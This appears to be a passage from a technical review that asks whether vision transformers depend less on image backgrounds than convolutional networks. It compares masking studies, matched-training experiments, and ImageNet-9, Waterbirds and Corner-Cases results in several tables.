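After fine-tuning, early masking beats late masking on new backgrounds by 8.6 points for ConvNeXt and 14.1 points for the ViT with both kinds of token. Most of this difference probably comes from background information in the features that late masking keeps. Early masking could also help by giving the network a clean outline of the bird, but that outline should help on ordinary CUB photographs as well, and there early masking leads by only 1.6 and 0.6 points.

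The 14-point gap is not enough to conclude that attention spreads more background information than convolution, because with patch tokens alone the ViT's gap is only 4.7 points, smaller than ConvNeXt's. The class token may add to the gap because it gathers information from the whole image and has no position for the mask to remove. This can't be the full explanation, because the class token alone did better under late masking than the class and patch tokens combined.

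The final pooling step can greatly reduce the accuracy of frozen patch tokens. When late masking removes the background tokens from the average, accuracy rises from 24.7% to 71.6% on new backgrounds and from 62.2% to 84.2% on ordinary CUB photographs. The tokens in the last layer clearly don't all contain the same information, whereas they roughly did in the ViT that Ghiasi and colleagues studied. Training may explain the difference, since this ViT was pretrained with DINOv2, which uses no labels.

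Fine-tuning seems to increase leakage in ConvNeXt, or at least the effect of leakage. Late masking was 2.2 points behind early masking when the network was frozen and 8.6 points behind after fine-tuning. Habitat helps to identify the species in ordinary bird photographs, so fine-tuning can reward a network for using habitat information that reaches the bird's position.

Aniraj and colleagues also moved ConvNeXt's mask one stage earlier, to just before the final stage. Accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.0% for the base version and from 77.2% to 81.2% for the small one, both still well below the accuracy with early masking. Much of the leakage must therefore happen before the final stage. This is plausible because one 7×7 filter in ConvNeXt's third stage widens the theoretical receptive field by 6 × 16 = 96 pixels. Aniraj and colleagues could not find stable settings for the same test on ViT.

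The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. ConvNeXt was pretrained on ImageNet and used 224-pixel inputs, while ViT was pretrained with DINOv2 and used 518-pixel inputs. Fine-tuning without masks raised accuracy on new backgrounds by 10 points for ConvNeXt and lowered it by 8 points for the ViT with both kinds of token, but the difference in architecture, pretraining or input size could explain these opposite results.

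### Classifying from selected patches

*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) builds early masking into its patch-selecting network. One ViT selects patches from the whole image, and a second ViT classifies the image using only those patches. Before each softmax, the second ViT adds −∞ to the attention score of any pair that includes an unselected patch. Since e^(−∞) is 0, no information can pass to or from the unselected background patches.

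On Waterbird200, this network reached 86.2% without training on object outlines. A late-masking ViT that also finds the object's parts by itself scored between 75.8% and 76.8%, depending on the number of parts. Better masks don't seem to solve the problem, because late masking with a supervised segmentation network scored 74.8%. The paper concludes that background bias persists even with an ideal late mask.

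Late masking can score well above 76%. With patch tokens alone, it reached 84.5% in the 2023 study, less than two points below the two-stage network. The 74.8% figure matches that study's result for class and patch tokens together. Background information does leak into the object's tokens, but how much this lowers accuracy depends on which tokens the classifier uses and how the network was fine-tuned.

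The timing of the mask matters more than its sharpness. In the version with four parts, removing the second network, which leaves only late masking, lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 76.0%. Keeping the second network but replacing its all-or-nothing mask with gradual weights lowered accuracy only to 85.7%. Some of the 10-point loss may come from having one trained network instead of two. Giving the second network the whole image would help separate this effect from the effect of leakage.

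The background can still affect the two-stage network through the choice of patches, because the first ViT processes the whole scene and sometimes selects an unfamiliar background object as part of the bird. Discarding patches whose features were unusually far from those typical of their assigned part improved accuracy on Waterbird200 by another 0.5 to 1.1 points.

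## Do the differences remain when training and accuracy are matched?

Most of the comparisons so far involve networks that differ in training as well as architecture. When researchers train the two designs more similarly, some of the differences disappear, and attention doesn't seem necessary to explain most of the rest. The most closely matched background test compared ViT, Swin and ResNet networks trained with the same recipe. ViT-S depended more on the background than ResNet-50 when a small object was in the centre, but Swin-T did not, and changing the training images removed most of that difference.

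### Four things to match

A fair comparison of vision transformers and convolutional networks would match their pretraining data, training recipe, size and accuracy. Data and recipe are the most important to match because they can change background reliance even when the architecture stays the same, as the different results for ViT and DeiT on RIVAL10 suggest.

Researchers can train both networks with the same recipe, but this may handicap one of them. In adversarial training, for example, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) found in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that giving DeiT-S a ResNet's recipe lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by 6.6 points, and that giving ResNet-50 DeiT's optimiser made training collapse. Alternatively, researchers can train each network with the recipe that suits it. This compares the designs at their best, but the recipes could then explain any difference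 between the networks.

Networks are hard to match by size because parameter count is a poor measure of what a network can do. BiT-R152x4 has 936 million parameters and ConvNeXt-B has 88 million. Both are convolutional and pretrained on ImageNet-21k, yet Pinto and colleagues measured ImageNet accuracy of 84.5% for BiT and 85.5% for ConvNeXt, each with its recommended preprocessing. They also tried two theoretical measures of capacity and found neither useful for comparing different families of networks.

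Matching accuracy is a separate choice from matching training, because architecture may affect background reliance partly through accuracy. For example, attention might help a network recognise objects, and better recognition might make it rely less on the background. Matching accuracy would remove this effect, although it would matter to anyone choosing between the two designs. The comparison would then estimate only the part of the design's effect that accuracy doesn't account for, rather than the whole effect.

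Using the background can also raise a network's accuracy, so two networks with equal accuracy aren't necessarily equally good at recognising objects. Suppose network A recognises 84 of 100 objects without using the background, while network B recognises 80 this way and another 4 with the background's help. Both are 84% accurate on ordinary photographs, but on backgrounds that carry no useful information, A stays at 84% and B falls to 80%.

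Models matched on accuracy often differ in size or training, because when one design is less accurate at a given size, researchers have to enlarge it or train it differently to close the gap.

### DeiT-S and ResNet-50 with similar training

Bai and colleagues compared DeiT-S with ResNet-50, which is similar in size. They trained both on ImageNet-1k alone for 100 passes and reached accuracies of 76.8% and 76.9%. At first, DeiT-S used the AdamW optimiser with RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix, while ResNet-50 used stochastic gradient descent without strong augmentation. They then changed ResNet-50's training recipe one part at a time.

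The difference in adversarial robustness disappeared when both networks used the same activation function. After adversarial training, DeiT-S correctly classified 40.3% of images altered by a 100-step attack, compared with 32.3% for ResNet-50. Replacing ResNet-50's activation function, ReLU, with the smoother GELU used in DeiT raised its score to 40.3%. Bai and colleagues treat this change as adopting part of the transformer's training recipe, but an activation function is part of the network. Because it isn't part of attention, the result still shows that a convolutional network can match DeiT-S's adversarial robustness without attention.

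A second attack pasted four textured patches over at most 10% of each image. DeiT-S classified 47.7% of these images correctly, and ResNet-50 classified 19.7% correctly. Training ResNet-50 with CutMix raised its accuracy to 49.1%, and adding RandAugment brought it to 52.4%. Like the masking tests, this attack covers part of an image and leaves the rest intact, so the result makes it more likely that ResNet-50's trouble with missing patches comes largely from its old training recipe. However, a patch designed to fool a network differs from a blank one.

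DeiT-S kept an advantage on three other test sets. ImageNet-A contains difficult natural photographs, some with fog or partly hidden objects. ImageNet-C applies 75 corruptions to ordinary images, and Stylized ImageNet repaints their textures. The ImageNet-C score measures error, so lower is better, while the other columns give accuracy in percent.

| Network and training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C (error) | Stylized ImageNet |
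|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic recipe, 100 passes | 76.9 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT's recipe, 100 passes | 76.3 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found, 100 passes | 75.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| DeiT-S, 100 passes | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |
| ResNet-50, 300 passes | 78.1 | 8.8 | 50.3 | 9.5 |
| ResNet-101, 300 passes | 80.2 | 17.6 | 45.8 | 11.9 |
| DeiT-S, 300 passes | 79.9 | 19.2 | 42.8 | 15.1 |

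In tests by Bai and colleagues, the best training recipe closes 34% of the gap between the basic ResNet-50 and DeiT-S on ImageNet-A, 57% on ImageNet-C and 53% on Stylized ImageNet. By these figures, training explains more of the transformer's advantage than Bai and colleagues suggest. They conclude that differences in training are not the key and credit the transformer's attention-like architecture.

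DeiT-S's lead over ResNets is smaller when the models are matched on accuracy instead of size. After 300 passes through the training data, DeiT-S leads the similarly sized ResNet-50 by 10.4 points on ImageNet-A, but it is also 1.8 points more accurate on ImageNet. It leads ResNet-101, which has similar ImageNet accuracy but about twice as many parameters, by only 1.6 points on ImageNet-A. On Stylized ImageNet, the lead shrinks less, from 5.6 points over ResNet-50 to 3.2 over ResNet-101.

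ImageNet-A is also a poor test for this comparison. As Pinto and colleagues point out, its creators selected photographs that ResNets classify badly, so any ResNet starts at a disadvantage.

Two further experiments support an effect of architecture. Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-S, and it scored only 5.2% on ImageNet-A. A DeiT-S trained to imitate a ResNet-50 scored 10.9%, above its teacher's 4.5%. They also fed the output of a small ResNet into a small DeiT. This hybrid did better than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A and Stylized ImageNet but worse than DeiT-S.

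None of these tests isolates the effect of the background. An ImageNet-A photograph may be difficult because of an unusual scene, but also because of fog or an odd viewpoint. ImageNet-C and Stylized ImageNet change the object and the background together. DeiT-S could do better on all three and still depend on backgrounds as much as ResNet-50 does.

### Does the remaining advantage require attention?

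Besides using attention, DeiT differs from ResNet-50 in other ways, such as cutting the image into patches and using different activation and normalisation layers. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such features could account for the advantage. Bai and Xie worked on both this study and the 2021 comparison.

*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* modified convolutional networks by cutting the input into patches, enlarging the filters, and removing some of the activation and normalisation layers. The resulting networks were as robust as transformers or more so, without any attention-like operations. So if the transformers' 2021 advantage came from their architecture, attention wasn't necessarily the reason. ConvNeXt also cuts its input into patches and uses large filters, which may be why it resembles transformers more than ResNet-50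 does in several earlier tests.

Pinto and colleagues' results for ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B fit this explanation. Trained only on ImageNet-1k, ConvNeXt-B scored 35.8% on ImageNet-A and Swin-B scored 34.4%. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised these scores by 16.8 and 15.5 points, roughly ten times the difference between the two networks' original scores. Pinto and colleagues caution that they had too few networks without ImageNet-21k pretraining to draw general conclusions.

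### ConvNeXt, Swin, ViT and BiT on ImageNet-9

Pinto and colleagues also tested 13 networks on ImageNet-9, which isolates the effect of the background, unlike ImageNet-A. All the networks had public weights pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, so the comparison matches the training data but not the training recipes. The table gives accuracies in percent and the BG-Gap in percentage points.

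| Network | ImageNet | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | 74.03 | 94.57 | 83.21 | 76.20 | 7.00 |
| BiT-R50x3 | 77.92 | 95.14 | 85.14 | 80.22 | 4.92 |
| BiT-R101x1 | 75.85 | 94.17 | 81.28 | 75.19 | 6.09 |
| BiT-R101x3 | 78.20 | 94.32 | 81.19 | 76.67 | 4.52 |
| BiT-R152x2 | 78.00 | 94.64 | 80.05 | 75.09 | 4.95 |
| BiT-R152x4 | 78.16 | 95.01 | 81.16 | 75.33 | 5.83 |
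| ConvNeXt-B | 85.53 | 97.95 | 93.95 | 90.42 | 3.53 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 86.29 | 98.20 | 95.19 | 91.63 | 3.56 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 86.58 | 98.49 | 95.23 | 92.30 | 2.93 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.01 | 97.36 | 92.35 | 88.00 | 4.34 |
| ViT-L/16 | 84.38 | 98.02 | 94.05 | 90.05 | 4.00 |
| Swin-B | 84.71 | 97.75 | 90.94 | 86.47 | 4.47 |
| Swin-L | 85.83 | 98.02 | 92.99 | 88.47 | 4.52 |

All three ConvNeXts have a smaller BG-Gap than any of the transformers. Pinto and colleagues conclude that attention alone doesn't protect a network from background bias, and that attention may not be the only reason transformers did better than small ResNets in earlier work.

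Swin and ConvNeXt are closely matched, and Swin's gap is larger by 0.94 points in the base size and 0.96 in the large size. Each difference is about one standard error if the accuracies vary independently, so this is only weak evidence that Swin depends more on the background.

ConvNeXt-B's lead on Mixed-Rand is much more secure, at 4.0 points. But its lead is 0.2 points on the original photographs and 3.0 on Mixed-Same, where the background fits the class. Most of its advantage therefore appears when the object is pasted onto a new background, even one that fits the class. On Waterbirds, ConvNeXt-B did worse than Swin-B when both were pretrained on the same dataset, so neither design depends less on the background in every test.

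### How much does accuracy predict?

Xiao and colleagues found in 2020 that more accurate networks generally had smaller BG-Gaps. A straight line fitted to Pinto and colleagues' 13 networks gives a rough estimate that the BG-Gap falls by 0.21 points for each extra point of ImageNet accuracy. In that fit, accuracy accounts for about 71% of the variation in the gap.

After this adjustment, the two designs differ little. The transformers' gaps are on average about 0.2 points larger than those of convolutional networks with the same accuracy. Models of the same design also differ from one another. For example, ViT-B/16 has a gap almost a point smaller than the line predicts, and Swin-L has one almost a point larger.

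However, the line should not serve as a general correction. When the six BiT networks are excluded, it predicts a fall of only 0.09 points per point of accuracy, and that smaller fall depends mainly on ViT-B/16. Much of the relationship therefore comes from the difference between the BiT networks and the newer ones, which were also trained differently.

Networks with almost equal accuracy can have very different gaps, as ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 did in the 2020 tests. Accuracy also can't explain the difference between Swin's and ConvNeXt's gaps, since it predicts at most 0.2 of the roughly one point between them at either size.

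### Why the 2021 comparison of ViT and BiT is hard to trust

Paul and Chen found a smaller BG-Gap for BiT than for ViT-L/16, but BiT seemed to perform below its usual level in their tests. Pinto and colleagues obtained almost the same ImageNet-9 scores for BiT-R101x3 and identified preprocessing as a likely cause of the poor performance. They had shrunk every image to 256 × 256 pixels and cut out the central 224 × 224. With the preprocessing recommended for BiT, the accuracy of BiT-R101x3 on ImageNet rose from 78.2% to 84.2%, close to its published figure, while the accuracy of the newer networks barely changed.

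Paul and Chen probably used similar preprocessing, in which case both studies underestimate BiT's accuracy on ImageNet-9. The preprocessing's effect on the BG-Gap is unclear, because better preprocessing could raise the Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand scores by different amounts.

ViT-L/16 changed even more between the two studies. On Mixed-Rand, it scored 81.7% in 2021 and 90.1% in Pinto and colleagues' tests, and its BG-Gap fell from 6.8 points to 4.0. A likely reason is that the two studies used weights from different training recipes. This 2.8-point change within one architecture is larger than the 2.2-point difference between ViT and BiT in 2021. ViT-L/16 now has a smaller gap than BiT-R101x3, which reverses their 2021 order.

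### An easy cue next to a difficult one

Pinto and colleagues also tested whether attention stops a network from relying on an easy cue. They joined a handwritten digit and a small colour photograph into one image. Each digit always appeared with the same kind of object, for example 0 with a car and 1 with a truck, so a network could learn the two classes from either half. After fine-tuning all 13 networks on these images, they randomised one half at a time.

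Randomising the digits reduced every network's accuracy to between 48% and 53%, about the level of guessing. When the photographs were randomised instead, 12 of the 13 networks scored above 99% and ViT-L/16 scored 95.7%. Both types of network had therefore learned the digit and almost entirely ignored the photograph. In ViT-B/16, attention did not favour the digit in the first layer, but the digit received more attention in later layers.

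The experiment contradicts the idea that attention makes a network use all the available evidence. But the digit resembles a simple background that always predicted the object during training, so the networks had no reason to learn to use the photograph. Transformers and convolutional networks could still differ in how well they learn from exceptions like those in Waterbirds.

### Background tests with one training recipe

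*ForAug* (2025), which the discussion of saliency maps mentioned, comes closer to a full match. It introduces a method of the same name for training and testing networks on recombined images. The method has three steps:

1. A segmentation model outlines the labelled object, and an inpainting model fills the hole with plausible scenery.
2. Six trained classifiers, drawn from the ViT, Swin and ResNet families, help select the outline that keeps most evidence for the class in the object and least in the background.
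3. The method pastes the object onto a chosen background, at a chosen size and position.

*ForAug* measures background robustness by how much accuracy falls when backgrounds from an object's own class are replaced with backgrounds from any class. Most pasting flaws cancel out, as in BG-Gap. Unlike ImageNet-9, the test covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so it can also detect confusion between similar classes. However, the second step favours backgrounds with little evidence for the class, which probably makes the loss smaller than it would be with unedited backgrounds.

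The first version of the paper used the same training settings for every network. A later version keeps these settings for ViT, Swin and ResNet. All three train on ImageNet-1k alone for 300 passes, with the same optimiser, learning rate, batch size and augmentation, which includes CutMix. The later version trains DeiT with a different optimiser and with RandAugment, Mixup and random erasing. Since DeiT and ViT have the same architecture here, comparing them shows the effect of the training settings.

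The later version also reports accuracy on Corner-Cases, a test set that varies the size and position of objects as well as their backgrounds. Its creators cut each object out as a rectangle and pasted it either onto its original scene, with the original object removed, or onto a random scene. The table gives the percent accuracy of networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, averaged over three training runs. The objects are in the centre of a 224-pixel image.

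| Network | ImageNet | 56 pixels, own scene | 56 pixels, random | 84 pixels, own scene | 84 pixels, random | 112 pixels, own scene | 112 pixels, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 79.1 | 40.5 | 10.3 | 56.8 | 31.3 | 70.9 | 55.2 |
| ViT-B | 77.6 | 37.9 | 14.0 | 51.5 | 27.3 | 64.7 | 46.3 |
| ViT-L | 75.3 | 32.8 | 14.8 | 42.7 | 21.3 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Swin-T | 77.9 | 41.2 | 17.4 | 60.0 | 39.6 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
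| Swin-S | 79.4 | 41.3 | 18.4 | 59.2 | 39.1 | 71.5 | 56.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.3 | 48.6 | 23.0 | 65.8 | 44.4 | 73.2 | 56.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 79.4 | 47.8 | 20.4 | 64.9 | 41.1 | 73.6 | 56.2 |
| DeiT-S | 80.1 | 46.3 | 13.1 | 62.8 | 37.1 | 73.3 | 58.8 |
| DeiT-B | 81.9 | 48.1 | 15.8 | 64.0 | 39.0 | 74.1 | 59.1 |
| DeiT-L | 79.3 | 39.2 | 10.5 | 55.7 | 30.3 | 68.5 | 51.7 |

ViT-S, Swin-T and ResNet-50 share training data and a training recipe, have between 22 and 29 million parameters, and differ by at most 1.2 points in ImageNet accuracy. With 84-pixel objects, a random background lowers accuracy by 25.5 points for ViT-S, 20.4 for Swin-T and 21.4 for ResNet-50. The 4.1-point gap between ViT-S and ResNet-50 is well beyond the variation between training runs, but the one-point gap between Swin-T and ResNet-50 is not.

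With 112-pixel objects, ViT-S loses 15.7 points, Swin-T loses 13.5 and ResNet-50 loses 16.3. The ResNet-50 figure may be unreliable because the paper reports identical results for centre and corner objects on random backgrounds at this size, and one of them may be a copying error.

The type of layer alone doesn't explain this pattern, since Swin-T uses attention but is closer to ResNet-50 than to ViT-S for the two smaller objects. Global attention might make a network depend more on the scene when the object is small, because most of the patches a token can attend to are then background. This would fit the prediction that Swin should resemble a convolutional network if global reach matters.

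Patch size is another possible cause. A centred square object 56 pixels wide contains four whole 16-pixel patches, which cover 33% of its area. At 112 pixels, whole patches cover 73%. Swin's 4-pixel patches fit both sizes exactly. ViT-S therefore mixes more of a small object with its surroundings before any attention is applied. Training a ViT with smaller patches and the same recipe would help separate the two explanations.

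Differences in starting accuracy also complicate the comparison. When a 56-pixel object is in a corner instead of the centre, ViT-S and ResNet-50 lose almost the same number of percentage points (22.2 and 22.1), but ViT-S loses a larger share of its accuracy. It falls from 28.6% to 6.4%, keeping 22% of its accuracy, whereas ResNet-50 falls from 35.1% to 13.0% and keeps 37%.

Corner-Cases has no counterpart to Mixed-Same either. Each rectangle includes some of the object's original background, and its edge probably stands out more against a random scene than against the original one. This edge, rather than misleading scenery, may cause part of each loss.

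### Effects of the recipe and the training images

The shared training recipe doesn't suit all the networks equally. ViT-L is 3.8 points less accurate on ImageNet than the much smaller ViT-S, and the same architecture gains 4.0 points with DeiT's recipe. Comparisons between the larger ViTs and ResNet-101 therefore provide little evidence about attention.

DeiT's training recipe also changes how much the background matters. With 112-pixel objects, a random background lowers ViT-B's accuracy by 18.4 points and DeiT-B's by 15.0. This 3.4-point difference is larger than any between ViT-S, Swin-T and ResNet-50 at the same object size. With 56-pixel objects, DeiT-B instead loses 8.4 points more than ViT-B. DeiT-B is still slightly more accurate on random backgrounds, so its larger loss comes largely from its higher accuracy when objects appear in their original scenes.

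The recipe has a similar effect on centre bias, which may have helped some networks on Waterbirds. *ForAug* divides the image into a 3 × 3 grid and compares accuracy for objects in the central cell with the mean for the other eight:

centre bias = 1 − (mean accuracy in the outer cells / accuracy in the central cell).

Centre bias is fairly similar for ViT-S (22.8%), Swin-T (21.6%) and ResNet-50 (24.0%). It is 18.9% for DeiT-S, which was trained with the other recipe.

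Training on recombined images changes the comparison further. The next table shows how many points of accuracy models lose when a centred object is moved from its own scene to a random one, after ordinary training and after training with ForAug.

| Network | 56 pixels, ordinary | 56 pixels, ForAug | 84 pixels, ordinary | 84 pixels, ForAug | 112 pixels, ordinary | 112 pixels, ForAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
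| ViT-S | 30.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 18.6 | 15.7 | 9.7 |
| Swin-T | 23.8 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 18.6 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 24.9 | 21.4 | 20.0 | 16.3 | 13.5 |

On 84-pixel objects, ViT-S goes from having the largest loss to tying with Swin-T for the smallest. On 56-pixel objects, it goes from losing 4.6 points more than ResNet-50 to losing 1.8 points more. So its global attention and 16-pixel patches don't force it to rely on the background as much as it did after ordinary training. ViT-S also seems to learn more than ResNet-50 from images in which the background no longer predicts the object.

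ForAug also raised the ImageNet accuracy of ViT-S by 2.3 points and that of ResNet-50 by only 0.5, so the two models were less well matched afterwards. Some of the improvement in ViT-S could come from better recognition in general. This problem does not arise with DeiT-S, whose ImageNet accuracy was 80.1% with ordinary training and 80.0% with ForAug. DeiT-S's accuracy on 112-pixel objects was also almost unchanged when they appeared in their own scenes (73.3% and 73.2%), but it rose from 58.8% to 62.3% when they appeared in random scenes. Changing the training images can therefore reduce background dependence even when the architecture is the same and ordinary accuracy barely changes.
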